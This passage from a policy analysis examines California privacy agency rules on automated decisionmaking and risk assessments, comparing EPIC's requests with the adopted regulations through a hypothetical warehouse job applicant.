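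The agency kept protections for certain security, fraud prevention and safety information in both the notice and the access right. It did not describe any duty to give the detailed justification that EPIC wanted. In response to business comments, it also added protection for trade secrets to both the notice and the access right. This addition could matter more to the warehouse applicant, since a retailer is more likely to call its scoring method a trade secret than to claim that explaining her score would help criminals.

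### Correcting the record and asking for another look

Suppose the retailer's answer shows that the software recorded the applicant's sixteen years of experience as six. The CCPA gives her a right to have inaccurate personal information corrected, so she can ask the retailer to fix the figure, but that right does not extend to the rejection itself.

EPIC saw this gap in the November 2024 draft. It asked the agency to state either that the right to correct includes reconsideration of a decision based on the wrong information, or that people have a separate right to reconsideration. It pointed to Colorado's AI Act, which had rights both to correct data and to appeal. Reconsideration would mean a new decision, not a guaranteed job. It would still matter if the vacancy were open or the retailer kept her score for later applications, though a business could object that it may have filled the job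 by the time the correction arrives.

The CPPA did not add a duty to reconsider when it changed the correction rule. It also removed a proposed requirement that businesses tell people they can complain to the agency and the state attorney general. The agency estimated that dropping this and a few related duties, across several CCPA rights, would save businesses more than $51.6 million.

A human appeal would come closest to what EPIC wanted. If the retailer had chosen the human appeal exception, it would have to let the applicant submit the interview recording, and a reviewer who could reverse the rejection would have to consider it. But the retailer can rely on the hiring exception instead, which requires no appeal. The applicant could then get an explanation and have her file corrected, but these rules would not require the retailer to reconsider her application.

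## Risk assessments: what businesses must examine, file and publish

A good risk assessment reveals problems before anyone has to complain. If the warehouse retailer had examined its interview software before using it, someone might have noticed that it often misheard people, or misheard some groups more than others.

EPIC wanted businesses to assess a wide range of activities, write down their reasoning, and share the results with the agency and the public. The adopted rules require assessments in many situations, but businesses can leave the most important reasoning out of the written report, and the agency will see the report only if it asks for it.

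### When a business must do an assessment

The CCPA does not define the "significant risk" that makes a risk assessment necessary. In March 2023, EPIC and two other groups asked the agency to interpret the term as any material or nontrivial risk. They pointed to a provision on credit reporting agencies, under which a security flaw is a significant risk if it "could reasonably result in" a breach. They also wanted any list of risky activities to be open-ended, so that businesses would have to assess new practices not on it.

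"Nontrivial" is a stretch as a reading of "significant", though the credit reporting provision gives it some support. An open-ended test would also leave each business to judge how risky its own practices are, and EPIC later objected to the ADMT definition for relying on that kind of judgment. The agency chose a list of specific activities. As CPPA describes the adopted version, a business must do an assessment if it:

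- sells personal information, or shares it for cross-context advertising
- processes sensitive personal information, with exceptions for some routine personnel work
- uses ADMT for a significant decision
- uses automated processing to draw inferences about applicants, workers or students whom it systematically observes
- draws such inferences from someone's presence in a "sensitive location"
- trains certain kinds of software on personal information

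In June 2025, EPIC still considered the triggers for handling personal data "sufficiently broad". Its objections concerned ADMT, profiling and AI training. The narrower definitions of ADMT and significant decision mean fewer assessments and fewer people with individual rights. However, the trigger for observing workers does not depend on those definitions, so workers kept more protection under the risk assessment rules than under the ADMT provisions. For example, an employer whose software rates call center staff from recordings of their calls must do an assessment even if a manager makes every decision.

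The agency removed the trigger for behavioral advertising, so a company that profiles people only on its own service may no longer need an assessment. EPIC replied that advertisers use race, gender and income, or stand-ins such as ZIP codes, to choose who sees ads for jobs, housing and schools, and that this is just as harmful when the data comes from a single company. The agency said it made the change to reduce the number of assessments, which does not answer EPIC's point about risk. A profile that records someone's race would still need an assessment, because race is sensitive personal information, but a profile built on ZIP codes might not.

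EPIC's complaint about public places is weaker. The California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 draft, *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), covered profiling in any "publicly accessible place", including stores, stadiums, streets and parks. The May 2025 draft covered only sensitive locations, such as hospitals, pharmacies, food pantries, schools, union offices and places of worship. EPIC's examples of what this left out mostly involve facial recognition. In one, the owner of Madison Square Garden used it to remove a lawyer whose firm was suing the company. A California arena that did the same would probably still need an assessment, since biometric data used to identify someone is sensitive personal information wherever a business collects it. Precise location data is also sensitive, so the change matters mainly for profiling that uses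 neither that nor identifying biometric data.

The November 2024 draft covered AI training if the resulting system was "capable of being used" for significant decisions, identification, deepfakes or generative models. The May 2025 draft covered it only if the business "intends to use" the system for a listed purpose, and dropped deepfakes and generative models from the list. EPIC warned that companies could avoid the requirement by saying they had no such plans. However, the rule defines intent in terms of a business's actions, which should make a bare denial less useful.

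The intent test works worst for general-purpose models. A company that trains a chatbot may have no plans to screen job applicants, even though some of its customers do. A customer that uses the chatbot as ADMT for hiring must do its own assessment, but by then the developer has already trained the model on the personal information. The old test was too broad, because almost any large language model is capable of ranking applicants.

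### What the business must examine and write down

Every version since November 2024 has required the business to consider its purpose, the data it will use, how it will collect and keep the data, the benefits, the harms to privacy and the safeguards. The May revision removed several more specific duties.

The most useful of these for the warehouse applicant concerned the quality of the data that ADMT uses. The retailer would have had to say how it would keep that data accurate, complete and representative, for example by explaining how it measured and limited errors. To answer properly, it would have had to compare some transcripts with the recordings.

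*Assessing the Assessments*, the June 2025 report from EPIC's risk assessment project, describes an Indigenous and Deaf woman who had to take a video interview that used speech recognition. The employer rejected her, and she received feedback to improve her oral communication. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, the EPIC law fellow who wrote the report, called this an apparent violation of antidiscrimination law.

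EPIC also complained that the May draft no longer required businesses to test ADMT and show that it was safe, which overstates what the earlier draft had required. By EPIC's account, a business had to say whether it had evaluated the software for accuracy and discrimination, so it could apparently have answered no. The question would still have been useful, because few companies would want a "no" on file if a rejected applicant sued. The adopted rules instead mention policies, procedures and training to prevent malfunction and discrimination as a safeguard that a business may consider.

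The CPPA also deleted a passage on evaluating the need for human involvement. It reasoned that ADMT now excludes uses with human involvement, but this seems backwards, because a business whose software decides alone has the most reason to ask whether a person should take part.

Another deleted sentence would have required businesses to explain how much each safeguard reduced the harms they had identified and how they would track new risks. Without it, the retailer can list encryption and staff training as safeguards without saying whether either reduces the risk of misheard interviews. The agency mostly explained these cuts, like its others, as a way to simplify implementation.

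The new "risk assessment report" was the change with the widest effect. A business must use it to document its purpose, data, operations and safeguards, as well as who supplied information and who approved the assessment. The business must still identify the benefits and privacy harms, but it no longer has to include them in the report.

The revised rules still require businesses to assess privacy risks, although EPIC claimed under one heading that they "do not require the assessment of privacy risks". But this duty is very hard to enforce, because businesses need not record that they considered those risks. If the agency asks a retailer whether it considered that its software might mishear people with strong accents, the retailer can simply say that it did.

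### Weighing the risks against the benefits

The November 2024 draft prohibited a business from using personal information where the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. In May 2025 the agency replaced this ban with a statement that the "goal" of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit such uses. EPIC said this left the provision "largely meaningless".

The CPPA answered that the new wording states the goal as the CCPA states it. That is true, so the wording does not conflict with the statute, but this answer does not explain why the agency went no further. The statute directs the agency to write rules that serve this goal, and a rule that only repeats the goal does little to achieve it.

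The statute refers to "restricting or prohibiting", so instead of a flat ban, the agency could have required a business to reduce the risk before going ahead, for example by having a person check every rejection.

The dropped ban may also have been weaker than EPIC's June comments suggest. Each business would have weighed the risks and benefits itself and could have counted its own profits as a benefit, so few businesses would have concluded that their own plans were illegal. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America had made this criticism in February, arguing that self-certification alone would not protect consumers. In June, EPIC said the same draft had "some teeth" because the agency could review assessments. EPIC was right that review mattered, but in February it had asked for the agency to have explicit authority to overrule businesses because it thought the draft didn't provide it.

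### What the agency receives

EPIC's original request, made with its partners in 2023, was far more demanding than anything the agency proposed. It would have required businesses to file every assessment in full, with a plain-language summary, 14 days before starting the activity it covered. They would also have had to file again 14 days before any material change and review each assessment at least every six months.

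They compared this to filing a tax return. The tax authority cannot examine every return closely, but people fill them in more carefully because it might examine theirs. This is a good argument for filing, but the timetable is harder to defend because a company that often changes its software could spend much of the year waiting out 14-day periods.

| | EPIC's 2023 request | November 2024 draft | May 2025 draft and adopted rules |
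|---|---|---|---|
| What businesses file routinely | Full assessment and summary | Abridged assessment | Counts, types of activity and data, attestation |
| What the agency can request | Already has everything | Full assessment | Report, which may omit benefits and harms |
| When businesses update after a material change | 14 days before it | Immediately | Within 45 days after it |
| What the public can see | Searchable database of summaries | Agency's overall report | Agency's overall report |

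Under the November 2024 draft, businesses would have given the agency an abridged assessment stating which activity triggered the assessment, why they were using the data, what categories of data they used and what safeguards they had. In February 2025, EPIC asked the agency to add a plain-language explanation of why the benefits outweighed the harms, which the December 2023 draft had included. The agency instead dropped the abridged assessment.

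The retailer's filing might now show that it did four assessments, one of them for ADMT, and that they involved audio recordings and employment history. It would not describe the hiring software or its risks. An executive must certify the filing under penalty of perjury, attesting that the assessments took place but not that they were done well.

EPIC's strongest legal argument rests on the CCPA, which tells the agency to make businesses "submit" a risk assessment to it regularly. Neither a count of assessments nor a promise that one exists is a risk assessment in any ordinary sense. The agency can request the report, which the business must then send within 30 days, but sending a report on request is different from submitting it regularly.

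The filings may be more useful for enforcement than EPIC suggested. If a large employer known for automated hiring reports no ADMT assessments, the agency will have a reason to ask why. The counts could also show how common each activity is. But they will not help much with the public report the CCPA requires from the agency, which is supposed to summarize the assessments themselves.

### Publication and trade secrets

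In February 2025, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America proposed that the agency put the abridged assessments in a searchable public database. They argued that outside groups could spot problems that a small agency would miss, that businesses could learn from each other's safeguards, and that the agency would save the cost of handling records requests. However, publication might make businesses less frank, since a company that expects reporters to read its assessment may have lawyers write it. EPIC expected public scrutiny to discourage businesses from doing the bare minimum.

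EPIC argued that risk assessments held by the agency would be public records under the California Public Records Act, which covers writings about the public's business that a state agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained". It cited a 2013 court ruling that certain private equity documents were not public records because the University of California had not prepared, owned, used or retained them.

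After the May revision, that case works against EPIC. The agency reduced what businesses must file, so most assessments will stay in company files, where the public cannot use the act to request them.

EPIC also argued that risk assessments "categorically" fall outside California's trade secrets law. It said that the assessments have no independent economic value because businesses write them to comply with the law, and that the CCPA already requires businesses to tell consumers much of what the assessments contain. The second argument is persuasive for the purpose of the processing and the categories of data, which made up much of the abridged assessment.

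The argument from purpose is much weaker. A business could reply that a document written for a regulator can still contain a valuable secret, such as which interview answers best predict a good manager. The agency accepted a similar concern about notices and explanations to consumers.

EPIC seems to have moved toward this view. In its June 2025 report, it acknowledged "the problems that trade secrets protections will pose" for publishing assessments and said it was developing new strategies to deal with them. Redacting the secrets would be the obvious compromise, and EPIC had suggested narrow redactions for full assessments in 2023.

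### Who can overrule a business

EPIC endorsed language from the ACLU of Northern California that would give the agency the final decision. Under this proposal, if the agency doubted that an activity's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, it could demand more evidence. If it then found probable cause for a violation, it could hold a hearing and order the business to restrict or stop the activity.

This procedure follows the statute more closely than the flat ban did, because it allows for restrictions as well as prohibitions. It would also have required difficult judgments from the agency. In the warehouse case, officials would have had to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants the retailer's savings on recruiters could justify. The agency did not adopt the procedure.

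The agency can still act against a business that does no assessment, files false information or refuses to produce its report. Businesses must keep assessments for at least five years or as long as the processing continues, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*. The CCPA separately limits data collection to what is necessary, and a report on what a business collects and why could help the agency enforce that limit. The agency may be able to stop some harmful practices that way, even though it cannot simply rule that a business weighed the risks wrongly.

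### The dispute over cost

Businesses objected that the rules would require too much paperwork and cost too much, especially for small companies. In reply, EPIC cited the agency's economic analysis, which estimated that the November 2024 risk assessment requirements would cost $6,768 per firm in the first year. EPIC added that many companies already do similar assessments under European or Colorado law.

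That is a modest sum for a large retailer, but an average is a poor guide for a company with dozens of activities to assess. The point about existing assessments doesn't apply to a business that operates only in California. The adopted rules let a business reuse an assessment from elsewhere if it adds whatever else California requires. EPIC had accepted such reuse in 2023, provided the business also reconsidered its conclusions in light of the added information.

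EPIC opposed lighter requirements for companies with less than $25 million in revenue, because a small company can hold data on 100,000 people. It expected assessments to be cheaper anyway for small companies with simple activities.

On benefits, EPIC quoted the agency's estimate that a 12.6 percent reduction in seven kinds of cybercrime would save California businesses about $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036. These figures are suspect because they imply that the same crimes would otherwise cost those businesses about $12 billion in 2027 and $526 billion nine years later. Much of any saving would presumably come from the cybersecurity audits, so the estimate is also poor evidence for the risk assessment rules.

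EPIC's arguments about specific requirements were stronger. The filing it wanted would have added little work to a proper assessment, because a business that has already weighed the risks and benefits can easily summarize its conclusions. This reasoning does not apply to the 14-day waiting periods, whose main drawback would be delay.

### EPIC's own model

*Assessing the Assessments* sets out what EPIC would put in an ideal law. The framework has eleven parts:

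- enforceable legal obligations
- clear thresholds
- a broad definition of who must comply
- assessments before deployment
- routine submission to regulators
- public access
- input from a wide range of people
- thorough content requirements
- specified methods for measuring effects on privacy
- expert and independent assessors
- strong penalties for noncompliance

California's rules do reasonably well on thresholds, since a list of activities is fairly easy to apply, but less well on outside input. A business must include employees who take part in the activity, such as the recruiters who use the hiring software, but consulting applicants or outside experts is optional. The rules also require approval from someone who helps decide whether the activity goes ahead. This gives the assessment some influence inside the company, but that person may also be the one who most wants to proceed.

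The report also urges businesses to do thorough assessments where no law requires them. Under the adopted rules, much of what EPIC wanted from the warehouse retailer is now voluntary in California as well, including a written account of the harms and how far the retailer's safeguards reduce them.
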